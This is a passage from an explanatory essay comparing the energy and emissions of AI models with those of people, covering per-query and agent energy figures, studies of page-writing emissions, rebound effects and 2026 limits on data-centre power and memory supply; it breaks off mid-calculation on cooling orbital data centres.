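However, a company may replace its model within a year or two, while a person works for decades. A reply quoted by The Indian Express made this point, calling GPT-4 already dead. A model's short life matters most when each answer takes little energy. Bahi cites a figure of one billion ChatGPT messages a day in December 2024. At that rate, 310 GWh spread over a year's 365 billion answers would add 0.85 watt-hours to each. This is more than twice OpenAI's figure of 0.34 watt-hours for producing an average answer. The share per answer would be smaller for a busier service. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot's reply takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including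 part of the development energy.

Companies could replace these estimates with their own records, but they have published little useful data. Willison, a programmer who follows AI's energy use on his blog, considers a 2025 report by the French company Mistral the most detailed from any large AI developer. Even that report combined the emissions from training Mistral's model with those from 18 months of use, so readers can't work out training's share.

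For rare skills, the energy needed to raise one child is too low an estimate of the human total. Thousands of children study the board game Go seriously for each one who becomes world champion, and the champion stays at the top for perhaps ten years. A Go program at that level needs to be trained only once. But the other children grow up and do other things, so it would be wrong to count all their food toward the champion's total.

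### The 100 billion ancestors

Altman's appeal to human history also allows a rough calculation. If the 100 billion people who have ever lived each used 100 watts for an average of 30 years, they needed about 26 MWh per person, or 2.6 × 10¹² MWh in total. The world now uses that much commercial energy in about 15 years.

The size of the number hardly matters, though, because AI benefits from the same history. In *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* (2026), Tom's Hardware asks whether AI's total shouldn't also include the energy behind human evolution and the Renaissance, since people designed ENIAC, an early electronic computer. The point applies even more directly to language models because they learn from human writing, which would contain no science if people hadn't worked it out.

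Adding the same past energy use to both sides does not change the difference between them. Grok 4's training still took about 310 GWh more than one childhood. The ratio falls from 17,700 to one to almost exactly one to one, but only because the 2.6 × 10¹² MWh added to each side is so much larger than either original figure. Adding that much to the energy use of a pocket calculator and a supercomputer would make them look equally efficient too.

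One could defend Altman by separating genes from culture. A newborn has a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model usually starts training from random numbers. Training may therefore have to supply some of what the child inherits, in which case some of evolution's energy should count only toward the human total. This seems partly right, and it might help explain why models need so much more text than children do. But people with evolved brains wrote that text and designed the model, so the model also benefits indirectly from many of evolution's results. Evolution's energy was also used only once, and everyone who inherited the results shares it. If a training run's energy is spread over all the model's uses, evolution's energy should be spread over all those people.

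### The energy of one answer

Altman's claim about individual answers doesn't depend on childhood or history. In a June 2025 blog post quoted by Willison, he wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues object that he didn't explain how he got the figure or which parts of the system he counted. They measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, adds that Altman published his number before OpenAI released GPT-5.

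The energy in Altman's figure would run a 20-watt brain for 61 seconds or a 100-watt body for 12 seconds. For Google's figure, the times are 43 seconds and 9 seconds.

Whether a chatbot uses less energy than a person to answer a question depends on how long the person would take. Bahi's standard short answer is 250 to 500 tokens (word fragments) long, or roughly 190 to 375 words. Someone typing 40 words a minute would need about five to nine minutes to write that much, even without stopping to think. In that time the brain uses 1.6 to 3.1 watt-hours and the whole body 8 to 16, so the chatbot uses much less energy. But a person asked for the capital of Peru can say "Lima" in two seconds, and in that time the brain uses about a thirtieth of the energy of an average ChatGPT query.

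Altman's "probably" therefore seems fair for ordinary written answers, if the machine's answer is as good as the person's. Studies of whole tasks can test this more fully. He was also right about the iPhone, since charging a phone takes about 12 watt-hours and 1.5 charges would therefore use about 50 times his figure for the average query.

### Long reasoning and agents

These comparisons change when a model reasons at length or works as an agent. Bahi's reference value for a reasoning answer is 4.7 watt-hours, though nine of the ten estimates behind it come from one modelling study. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a paper on reducing the emissions of AI agents, cites 33.8 watt-hours for a long prompt to GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. That would charge a phone nearly three times, so Goenka's figure would be too low for this kind of query.

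The evidence on agents comes mostly from two people who studied their own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), Zeke Hausfather reports that he typed 1,138 prompts in eight weeks. These prompts set off more than 14,000 runs of the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of the tokens were earlier material that the agent reread at each step, and only 0.4% were newly written text. Hausfather knew the token counts exactly but had to estimate the energy, and three published methods gave totals of 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours. His central estimate works out to 150 watt-hours per prompt. Bahi's value for an agent task comes from the same log, so it isn't independent confirmation of Hausfather's estimate.

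In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated a median of 41 watt-hours per session, compared with about 600 for Hausfather. Most of the difference is because Hausfather's median session processed about 17 times as many tokens. Couch calls his estimate napkin math. As a check, he scaled it up from his own spending to Anthropic's revenue and got 85 megawatts for running all of Anthropic's models, close to another analyst's estimate of more than 80.

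| Use of AI | Energy | Would run a 20 W brain for | Would run a 100 W body for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Long GPT-5 prompt, high reasoning | 33.8 Wh | 1.7 hours | 20 minutes |
| Couch's median coding session | 41 Wh | 2 hours | 25 minutes |
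| One of Hausfather's agent prompts | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Couch's median day | 1,300 Wh | 65 hours | 13 hours |
| Hausfather's average day | 3,000 Wh | 150 hours | 30 hours |

A 100-watt body uses 2,400 watt-hours a day, so on an average day Hausfather's agents used more energy than his body did. They could still be more efficient than a person if a typical prompt replaced more than an hour and a half of human work. Hausfather compares counting prompts to counting car trips while ignoring their distance.

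Altman was talking about asking ChatGPT a question, so the agent figures don't refute him. But they make his claim a less useful guide to AI in 2026, because people increasingly use AI for much longer tasks. Couch and Hausfather are unusually heavy users, though, and most people still send short messages to free chatbots.

### Whether childhood is a cost of producing answers

Many of Altman's critics objected to the comparison itself rather than the arithmetic. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman* reports that people on social media called his remarks "dystopian" and "deeply antisocial and antihuman". Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, said he didn't want to see technology equated with human beings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). Another critic, quoted by The Indian Express, asked what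 sort of argument compares a tool with the person who uses it.

The objection behind these reactions is that people don't raise children to get answers out of them. A child's life matters for its own sake, and the food would be worth growing even if the child never went on to work. A company, by contrast, trains a model for its output. It is therefore reasonable to attribute all of the training energy to the model's answers, but not to attribute all of a child's food to the answers the adult later gives.

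This objection counts against treating childhood as energy spent to produce a worker, including in the calculation of 220 watt-hours per working hour. Altman's complaint about mismatched comparisons still holds, because it is a mistake to compare a whole training run with one human answer. The objection also doesn't affect the figures for energy per answer. Someone can think that people have value beyond their work and still want to know how much energy an hour of that work takes.

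Altman seems to value people for more than their output. According to The Indian Express' edited transcript of the same interview, *Sam Altman at Adda*, he said he had really cared about the nurse who looked after him in hospital, and would have been unhappy with a robot, however smart.

The practical side of the objection matters more for electricity supply. Unless AI leads people to have fewer children, an OpenAI training run doesn't save any of the energy that goes into raising them, so its 310 GWh adds to what the world already uses.

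## The emissions of a page of text or a program, by person and by AI

Adults also go on using energy whether or not an AI does some of their work, which makes it hard to compare a person with an AI on a single task. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (2024). They concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less CO₂e than a person for each page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less for each image. (CO₂e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, counts every greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) Their figures are for AI systems from early 2023, such as the first versions of ChatGPT.

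### Counting one page

Tomlinson and colleagues assumed that a person writes 300 words an hour, a speed that a writers' magazine attributes to Mark Twain. A 250-word page then takes 50 minutes. The average American is responsible for about 15 tonnes of CO₂e a year, or 1.7 kg an hour, so the page accounts for about 1,400 g. For an Indian writer, at 1.9 tonnes a year, it accounts for 180 g. Using a 75-watt laptop adds 27 g.

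The estimate for ChatGPT starts with the 552 tonnes emitted in training GPT-3. It assumes that OpenAI retrains the model every month and answers 10 million queries a day, so each query accounts for 1.84 g of the training emissions. Running the query adds 0.38 g, according to an informal online estimate, for a total of about 2.2 g.

Dividing 1,400 by 2.2 gives about 640, but the paper gives 1,100. The ratios for images match the printed figures. An average commercial illustration takes 3.2 hours, which amounts to 5,500 g of emissions for an American. The calculation for the image generator Midjourney relies on its chief executive's remark that an image might take as many as 50 quadrillion operations. A chip of the time would need 40 seconds for that and emit about 1.9 g, 2,900 times less than the American illustrator.

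Newer figures lower some estimates of AI's emissions and raise others. At OpenAI's figure of 0.34 watt-hours, an average query would emit about 0.13 g on the American grid, a third of the 2023 estimate, and the emissions from training are now spread over far more queries. But at Bahi's figure of 4.7 watt-hours, a reasoning answer would emit about 1.8 g, close to the 2023 total.

### Which of a person's emissions to count

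The industrial ecologist Stefan Pauliuk expects AI to emit less per page, but he thinks the study's method is poor enough to mislead people. His post, the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*, concerns life cycle assessment (LCA), the standard way of adding up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to waste. An LCA that compares two products has to state which parts of the economy produce each one and show that the two sets are comparable. Pauliuk objects most to counting a share of the writer's yearly footprint, because that footprint includes holiday flights, home heating and public services. He would accept counting food this way, but for buildings he would count only the office space the writer uses. He also finds the treatment of the AI's memory, network equipment, cooling and buildings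 incomplete.

Almost all of the writer's 1,400 g of emissions continues when ChatGPT writes the page, because the writer still eats and heats a home. Using AI reduces these emissions only if something else changes, for instance if the laptop stays off or the writer no longer drives to work.

Tomlinson answered early critics in an interview with UC Irvine, his university. He conceded that ChatGPT looks terrible next to a word processor, but argued that it should be compared with a person because it does the job of a human collaborator. That seems right for a tool that drafts whole pages, though it leaves open which of the person's emissions to count.

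Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) gave a fuller defence in a second study, *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*. They argue that an employer effectively rents part of a person's life. The salary pays for much more than the calories used in typing, so the emissions of those hours, from commuting to basic living, count towards the emissions of the work. This is a coherent way to share out responsibility for existing emissions, but it works less well as a forecast, because most of a worker's emissions continue after the employer replaces the worker and stops paying the salary.

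The ratio for the American's page changes a great deal with what one counts:

| What is counted | Person | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's whole footprint, against training and query | 1,400 g | 2.2 g | 640 |
| The same, adding the footprint of whoever writes the prompt | 1,400 g | 32 g | 44 |
| Writer's laptop only, against training and query | 27 g | 2.2 g | 12 |
| Laptop on both sides, without training | 27 g | 1.0 g | 28 |

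The second row uses a figure from Tomlinson and colleagues. They note that a person who spends a minute writing the prompt and four seconds waiting has a footprint of 30 g in that time, about 15 times the AI's. The last two rows count only the extra energy a person uses while writing. Nearly all of it goes to the laptop, because the body and brain use about the same power whether or not the person is writing. The last row leaves out training because it has already happened and one more page doesn't add to it.

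AI still emits less in every row, but the lower ratios depend heavily on the assumptions about the person's laptop and typing speed. A laptop that drew 15 watts instead of 75 would emit about 5 g, only two and a half times the AI's 2.2 g. Someone who typed a routine page at 40 words a minute would finish in about six minutes, and even the 75-watt laptop would then emit only 3.4 g. Writing a page by hand in daylight would emit less than the AI.

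### A more cautious comparison

Ren and colleagues compared a person and an AI writing a 500-word page, which takes a person 100 minutes at Mark Twain's speed. For the person's energy, they counted only household electricity. For the AI's, they took published measurements of Llama-3-70B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, and added the energy used by the rest of the server and the cooling. They doubled the model's carbon and water figures to account for making the hardware, and left out the model's training and the person's education.

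| One 500-word page | American | Llama-3-70B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 850 Wh | 20 Wh | 44 |
| CO₂e | 800 g | 15 g | 53 |
| Water | 5.7 litres | 0.14 litres | 40 |
| Cost | $12.08 | $0.08 | 150 |

Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, used about 0.24 watt-hours, roughly 1/3,500 of what the American writer used. An Indian writer used only 3.4 times as much energy as Llama, compared with 44 times for the American. Both people write the same page in the same time, so the difference reflects only how much electricity their households use.

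Ren and colleagues also left out the writer's computer, to avoid counting electricity twice. This omission affects the Indian comparison more than anything else does. They assign the Indian writer 66 watt-hours for the page, but a 75-watt laptop would use 125 watt-hours in the time it takes to write it. If only the laptop's electricity is counted, a writer in either country uses about six times as much energy as Llama.

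They warn that larger models could use more energy than people do, especially people in India. Meta's largest model at the time had 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with 70 billion for the one they studied. If energy use rises in proportion, the larger model would need about 113 watt-hours to write a page, more than the Indian writer's 66 but well below the American's 850. These figures may be too high for 2026. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for a median Gemini prompt, about one-eightieth of the figure for the smaller Llama model, though many of those prompts may have asked for less than a page.

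### Drafts and extra pages

Pauliuk also doubts that one page from an AI replaces one page from a person, because people generate many versions with AI and pick one, whereas a writer's average speed over a long period already includes corrections. Tomlinson and colleagues reply in effect that people revise both kinds of text, so they left revision out. Whether that is fair depends on whether Mark Twain's 300 words an hour includes revision. It would take about 12 AI drafts to eliminate the AI's advantage if only the person's laptop is counted, but more than 600 if the person's whole footprint is counted. The dispute about drafts therefore matters mainly to those who already reject the larger ratios.

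Tomlinson and colleagues assumed that the AI's writing was good enough for its purpose. They conceded that AI at the time could not write a heavily referenced article on a niche scientific topic, which made its emissions for that task "effectively infinite". Tomlinson told UC Irvine that he also worried about people publishing poor text because it had become so easy to produce.

Cheap text could also raise total emissions, as both studies acknowledge. In Ren and colleagues' figures, AI cuts the cost of a page 150-fold but its energy use only 44-fold. If people kept spending the same amount on text, they would buy 150 times as many pages and use 3.4 times as much energy, even counting the writer's household electricity as saved. Demand might not grow nearly that much, since people would have to want the extra pages. But Tomlinson and colleagues describe one way it could, in which AI tailors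 every book, film and school worksheet to each person.

A writer can also cause emissions in the time that AI saves. *AgentDecarbonizer* equates 6.6 kg of CO₂e with driving a car for 25 km. At that rate, driving about 100 metres more would cancel the 27 g saved by leaving the laptop off.

### Programs

With programs, it is easier to check that a person and a model have produced the same thing, because both can be given the same problem and tests. Hou and Ji (2024), in *Comparing Large Language Models and Human Programmers for Generating Programming Code*, entered models in online coding contests. With the best prompting method, GPT-4 beat 85% of the human contestants in most of the contests, and its programs ran about as efficiently as theirs.

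How efficiently a program runs can matter more than the energy used to write it. Suppose a program uses one joule per run and a company runs it a million times a day, for a daily total of 278 watt-hours. If an AI's version were 10% less efficient, it would use an extra 28 watt-hours a day, and within a week the extra would exceed the 150 watt-hours Bahi estimates for a whole coding task. More accurate models don't necessarily write more efficient programs. On hard problems from the practice site LeetCode, *AI-Powered, But Power-Hungry?* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1-mini was more accurate than GPT-4o and GitHub Copilot but came with higher energy use.

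### Agents and failed attempts

*Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki, 2026) estimated the energy AI agents used trying to fix real bugs in two open-source projects, Astropy and Django. A fix counted if it made the project's failing tests pass. The study started with 50 bugs and excluded the few runs that didn't finish, leaving 45 to 48 bugs for each model.

| Model | Model calls per bug | Bugs fixed | Energy per bug tried | Energy per bug fixed |
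|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54 | 25% | 2.3 Wh | 9 Wh |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 69% | 42 Wh | 60 Wh |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 39 | 81% | 29 Wh | 36 Wh |

The last column divides the energy per bug tried by the success rate, so it includes the energy used on failed attempts. Ruf and colleagues estimated only 0.5 to 2.8 g of emissions per fixed bug, but they used the emissions figure for Sweden's grid, which emits about a fifteenth as much per kilowatt-hour as the American one. On the American grid, GPT-5.3-codex would emit about 15 g.

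The smallest model uses the least energy per fixed bug, but someone still has to fix the bugs it failed on. If a programmer with a 75-watt laptop needs an hour per bug, fixing all 48 by hand would take 3,600 watt-hours. GPT-4.1-mini uses 110 watt-hours on its attempts and leaves 36 bugs for the programmer, for a total of about 2,800. GPT-5.3-codex uses 1,400 and leaves nine, for a total of about 2,100. GPT-5.3-codex therefore needs less energy for the whole list, even though it uses four times as much per fixed bug.

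These figures are too low, however, because Ruf and colleagues counted energy only for the text the models wrote. They left out running the tests, any checking by people, and the text the models read, which included their own earlier work and made up over 99% of the tokens. *AgentDecarbonizer* attributes 73% of agents' emissions to reading, even though most of it takes little energy because stored results are reused. If the same share applied here, the energy would be about 3.7 times as high. GPT-5.3-codex would need 132 watt-hours per fixed bug, close to Bahi's estimate of 150 for a coding task. The totals for the whole list would become about 3,100 watt-hours with GPT-4.1-mini and 5,800 with GPT-5.3-codex, more than the programmer alone would use. But the 73% share rests on the assumption that energy per token follows OpenAI's prices, and Ruf and colleagues cite measurements suggesting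 that reading takes far less energy than writing. So the order of the two models is uncertain.

*AgentDecarbonizer* also tested an agent running on GPT-5.4 on a wider range of work, with 60 tasks such as summarising papers, making slides and debugging code. The largest took 103 model calls and 8.4 million tokens. On California's grid, the 60 tasks emitted an estimated 6.6 kg in total, an average of about 110 g per attempt, successful or not. An American's whole footprint reaches 110 g in about four minutes, while the laptop in Tomlinson and colleagues' study would take nearly three and a half hours to emit that much.

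More model calls don't always improve accuracy. Ruf and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check and revise its own answers to mathematics problems. Going from one call to three raised its accuracy from 44% to 59%, about the same as the larger GPT-4.1, while emitting a third less than that model. Two further calls didn't measurably improve accuracy and pushed emissions above the larger model's.

### Replacing a worker or helping one

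If an AI takes over a whole job, the emissions from the worker's equipment, office and commute might stop. The commute is probably the largest source for anyone who drives. At the rate *AgentDecarbonizer* uses, a day's commute of 20 km emits about 5.3 kg, as much as 48 of its agent tasks. An employer can use a per-task study to check whether the AI would emit less than this, but not to find out whether the worker will drive to another job or what the company will do with the money it saves.

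Most AI tools in 2026 leave the worker in place, so the worker's emissions continue. The tool has to save enough working time, or lead to enough extra finished work, to offset the emissions from its own electricity. Early evidence on time savings was discouraging. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes a trial by the research organisation METR in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had sped them up.

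Newer tools write more code, but people have to review it. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a Harvard study of more than 700 companies up to March 2026. After the companies adopted agents, they produced 30% more code, but changes took 49% longer to get through review, and the rate at which teams completed planned tasks didn't clearly change. The study also found no significant change in employment. If output is measured in completed tasks, the agents added to the companies' electricity use without a clear gain in output.

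In a study of over 100,000 programmers, lines of code rose by 741% with agents that work alongside the programmer, but software releases rose by only 20%, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. Suppose a programmer gets this 20% gain in releases while using agents as heavily as Couch, whose median day took 1,300 watt-hours. Emissions per release then fall by about 14% if we count an American's whole footprint over an eight-hour day, but energy per release rises to 2.6 times what it was if we count only the laptop and the agents. Total emissions rise either way, because the agents' electricity is added to the programmer's own footprint, which stays the same.

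## Whether power and materials are limiting AI in 2026

The electricity that AI agents add to a worker's footprint is used in data centres, which companies are building about as fast as they can get power and parts. If energy and materials put a hard limit on AI, the limit should appear first in this construction. Evidence up to late November 2026 suggests that shortages have slowed the growth and moved some of it elsewhere, but have not stopped it.

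### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. The 2025 figure is an average draw of about 55 gigawatts. Data centres' electricity use rose 17% in 2025, while total world demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

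The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. It expects AI-focused data centres to triple their use by then. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, puts the growth of conventional ones at 40%. These figures are enough to estimate AI's share. If A is the AI-focused part of the 485 TWh, then

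3A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950

and A is about 170 TWh, or 35% of the total, rising to just over half in 2030. The inputs are rounded, so 150 or 190 TWh would fit nearly as well. Some AI also runs in conventional data centres, and AI-focused ones do some other work.

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Running at that level all year would take 8.3 TWh, 1.7% of the electricity all data centres used in 2025.

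The IEA's projection of data centre electricity demand in 2030 has hardly changed since April 2025, when The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported it as 945 TWh. Since then, the yearly capital spending of five large technology companies has passed $400 billion, and the IEA expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026. The projection has not risen much with this spending because, according to the IEA, bottlenecks in power equipment and chipmaking have made the faster scenarios less likely. The IEA's figures imply that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will grow by about 25% a year until 2030, which is still very fast but half the 2025 rate of 50%.

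### Whether cheaper AI caused the growth

The IEA also estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in a year and each task took a tenth as much, they did the equivalent of 15 times the previous year's work. Much of the extra work was probably on more energy-intensive tasks, since the IEA estimates that video, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year.

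This looks like the Jevons paradox, but growth counts as rebound only if the efficiency gain caused it. Users respond to prices rather than energy use, so measuring the rebound requires knowing how fast prices fell and how much more people bought as a result.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running different models on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Epoch AI makes a similar estimate for completed tasks. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead built a price index for the whole market that adjusts each model's list price per token for its capability.

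| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on hard science questions | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on competition mathematics | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on fixing software bugs | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) |
| Epoch AI | Tasks completed | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Capability, across the models on sale | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) |

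The interval for software bugs is so wide that the price might not have fallen. Zhu's figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it averages list prices across the whole range of models, while the others follow the cheapest models at each level of performance. Zhu finds no fall between January and July 2026, and no clear fall in the price per completed task, though the data on tasks are limited.

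The best models have meanwhile become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the top-scoring model through a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They explain that this can happen even as prices fall. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the best score costs ten times as much as before. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that the cost of reaching any given level of performance soon falls, so the burden may not last. This helps customers who need a fixed level of performance, but those who always want the best model keep paying the higher price.

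How much more people buy when the price falls is what economists call the elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 1 means that a small percentage cut in price raises the quantity sold by the same percentage. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining, works through the consequences. Below 1, an efficiency gain still saves some energy, and above 1, total energy use rises. If the price of a task falls in step with its energy use, then

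total energy ∝ price^(1 − elasticity)

If the price fell tenfold, total energy use would fall by 37% at an elasticity of 0.8 and rise by 26% at an elasticity of 1.1.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate the short-run elasticity for language models at just above 1 and conclude that there is limited scope for the Jevons paradox. The scope for total use to rise above its old level does seem limited, but at an elasticity of 1 extra use already cancels the whole saving, so their estimate gives little reason to expect efficiency to reduce AI's electricity use. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion, arguing that efficiency used to help because people needed only a finite amount of computing, and that reasoning models have no such ceiling.

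The same formula, applied to spending, suggests that rebound is not the main cause of AI's growth. The IEA reports that the revenue of major model providers rose fivefold in a year. At an elasticity of 1.1, even a tenfold fall in price would have raised revenue by only 26%. For lower prices alone to explain the fivefold rise, the elasticity would have to be about 1.7 with a tenfold fall, or about 4 with the fall that Zhu measures. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from something else, such as better models, new users or companies spending in advance of demand. Active users tripled over the same period.

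Arguably, better models are themselves a product of efficiency, since nobody could have afforded to run today's agents at 2023 prices. A coding agent's electricity use counts as rebound if the agent is the old product at a far lower price per unit of capability, but not if it is a new product. Measurement is unlikely to settle which description is right, so the answer depends partly on what one counts as the output.

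A price cut that leaves the product unchanged is a cleaner test of rebound. OpenAI discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and Luna 13.8-fold. Use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose only 1.1-fold. These increases overstate the rebound, because most of the market share that the discounted models gained came from other companies' models, and switching models doesn't add new tasks. A proper test would track total use across all companies, and the electricity it requires, for much longer than three weeks.

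Ordinary data centres have a more encouraging record. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) notes that their workload rose by 340% while their energy use rose by only 20 to 70%, so the energy per unit of work fell by 61 to 73%. If the workload would have grown anyway, total energy use would have risen much more without these efficiency gains.

There is also a simpler reason not to expect efficiency to cut electricity use in 2026. When customers want more computing than companies can supply, a company that halves the energy per answer uses the freed capacity for more answers. OpenAI cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20% through better low-level code, but *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* says the company needs both such improvements and more data centres to meet demand. Under those conditions, the supply of chips and power determines how much electricity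 AI uses, and greater efficiency lets it do more work with that electricity.

### Chips, memory and turbines

Memory is the clearest case of spending growing faster than supply. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, makers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, took in 369% more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but shipped only about 4% more. Buyers therefore paid about four and a half times as much for each unit.

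AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a type of DRAM built for much faster access. It competes with ordinary DRAM for the same silicon wafers, as Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* explains, and AI data centres are likely to take about 70% of all DRAM this year. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* cites a forecast that production capacity will grow by 50% from 2026 to 2028. If AI took all of the increase, its supply would grow by about 31% a year, from 70 units to 120 for every 100 units of DRAM made in 2026. AI could therefore keep growing despite the shortage, as long as phone and laptop makers can't outbid AI companies for memory. Apple has already raised MacBook prices by $100 to $500, citing the cost of memory.

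The IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of Taiwan's Team Group considers a balanced market unlikely before late 2028, and SK Hynix, one of the three big producers, has sold out through 2029. Memory companies gain when customers rush to order, so their warnings deserve some suspicion, although price and shipment figures support them. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the opposite risk, that the new factories will leave the industry with too much capacity.

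Kauf lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks in power. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. These are all shortages of equipment or permission rather than of energy itself. Share prices are consistent with this. The IEA found that investors now link manufacturers of turbines and electrical equipment more closely to AI, while AI is too small to lift the energy sector as a whole.

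Water is harder to assess. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, find that companies' figures usually leave out the water used to generate electricity and make chips. Drought and water use give opponents reason to fight particular sites, so water is a local limit even where the national supply is ample.

### The Texas pause

Limits on electricity for data centres can be partly political, as in Texas. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing them permits.

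The agency had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, ending the second pause, but The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause on connections. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December. Abbott has since lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators pass new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

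Developers will build far less than the queue contains. In August it held requests for 474 gigawatts, over five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it put 66.4 gigawatts in the top tier and excluded 302.2 gigawatts from its first group study. Developers can request power in several places and build in only one, so a long queue is weak evidence of either demand or scarcity.

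Construction continued during the pause. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, reports that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at its Abilene campus by September. Kern cites Epoch AI, which converts this to 618 megawatts and estimates that the last two buildings came online around 1 November. Kern argues that the projects getting built have a customer and their own power supply, such as a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft without a grid connection. If so, the pause mostly delayed projects that depended on the public grid.

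### Building around the shortages

Generating power on site, usually with gas, lets a developer avoid waiting for a grid connection. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of such projects in the United States, of which about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. A data centre without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in load, so it has to install 30 to 70% more capacity than it uses. Turbines are scarce too, so some developers will have to wait for them instead.

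Technology companies have also signed contracts for nuclear power, including from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, and plan to install large batteries. They have been slower to build in remote places. Kauf counts 21 large data centers under construction in the United States, and 19 of them are within 65 km of a city with at least 100,000 residents.

Another response is to get more work out of the same hardware. Gundlach and colleagues find that models with freely downloadable weights offer the best value at low and moderate prices. Many of the stronger ones use a "mixture of experts" design, which runs only part of the network for each token. After accounting for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, the researchers estimate that better algorithms cut prices threefold each year. These gains don't require new power stations, though at present the savings mostly go into more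 output.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to get around the limits of the grid by running AI chips in orbit. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for clusters of solar-powered satellites that carry its AI chips and exchange data by laser. It intends to launch two test satellites with the company Planet by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for orbital computing. A satellite in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, and Google says solar panels there could produce up to eight times as much energy as they would on the ground. The satellites also need no land, cooling water or grid connection.

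Cooling is the most common objection, because there is no air or water in space to carry heat away. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat panel at 300 kelvin (27 °C) that radiates from both sides, at 90% of the theoretical maximum, gets rid of

2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 830 watts per square metre

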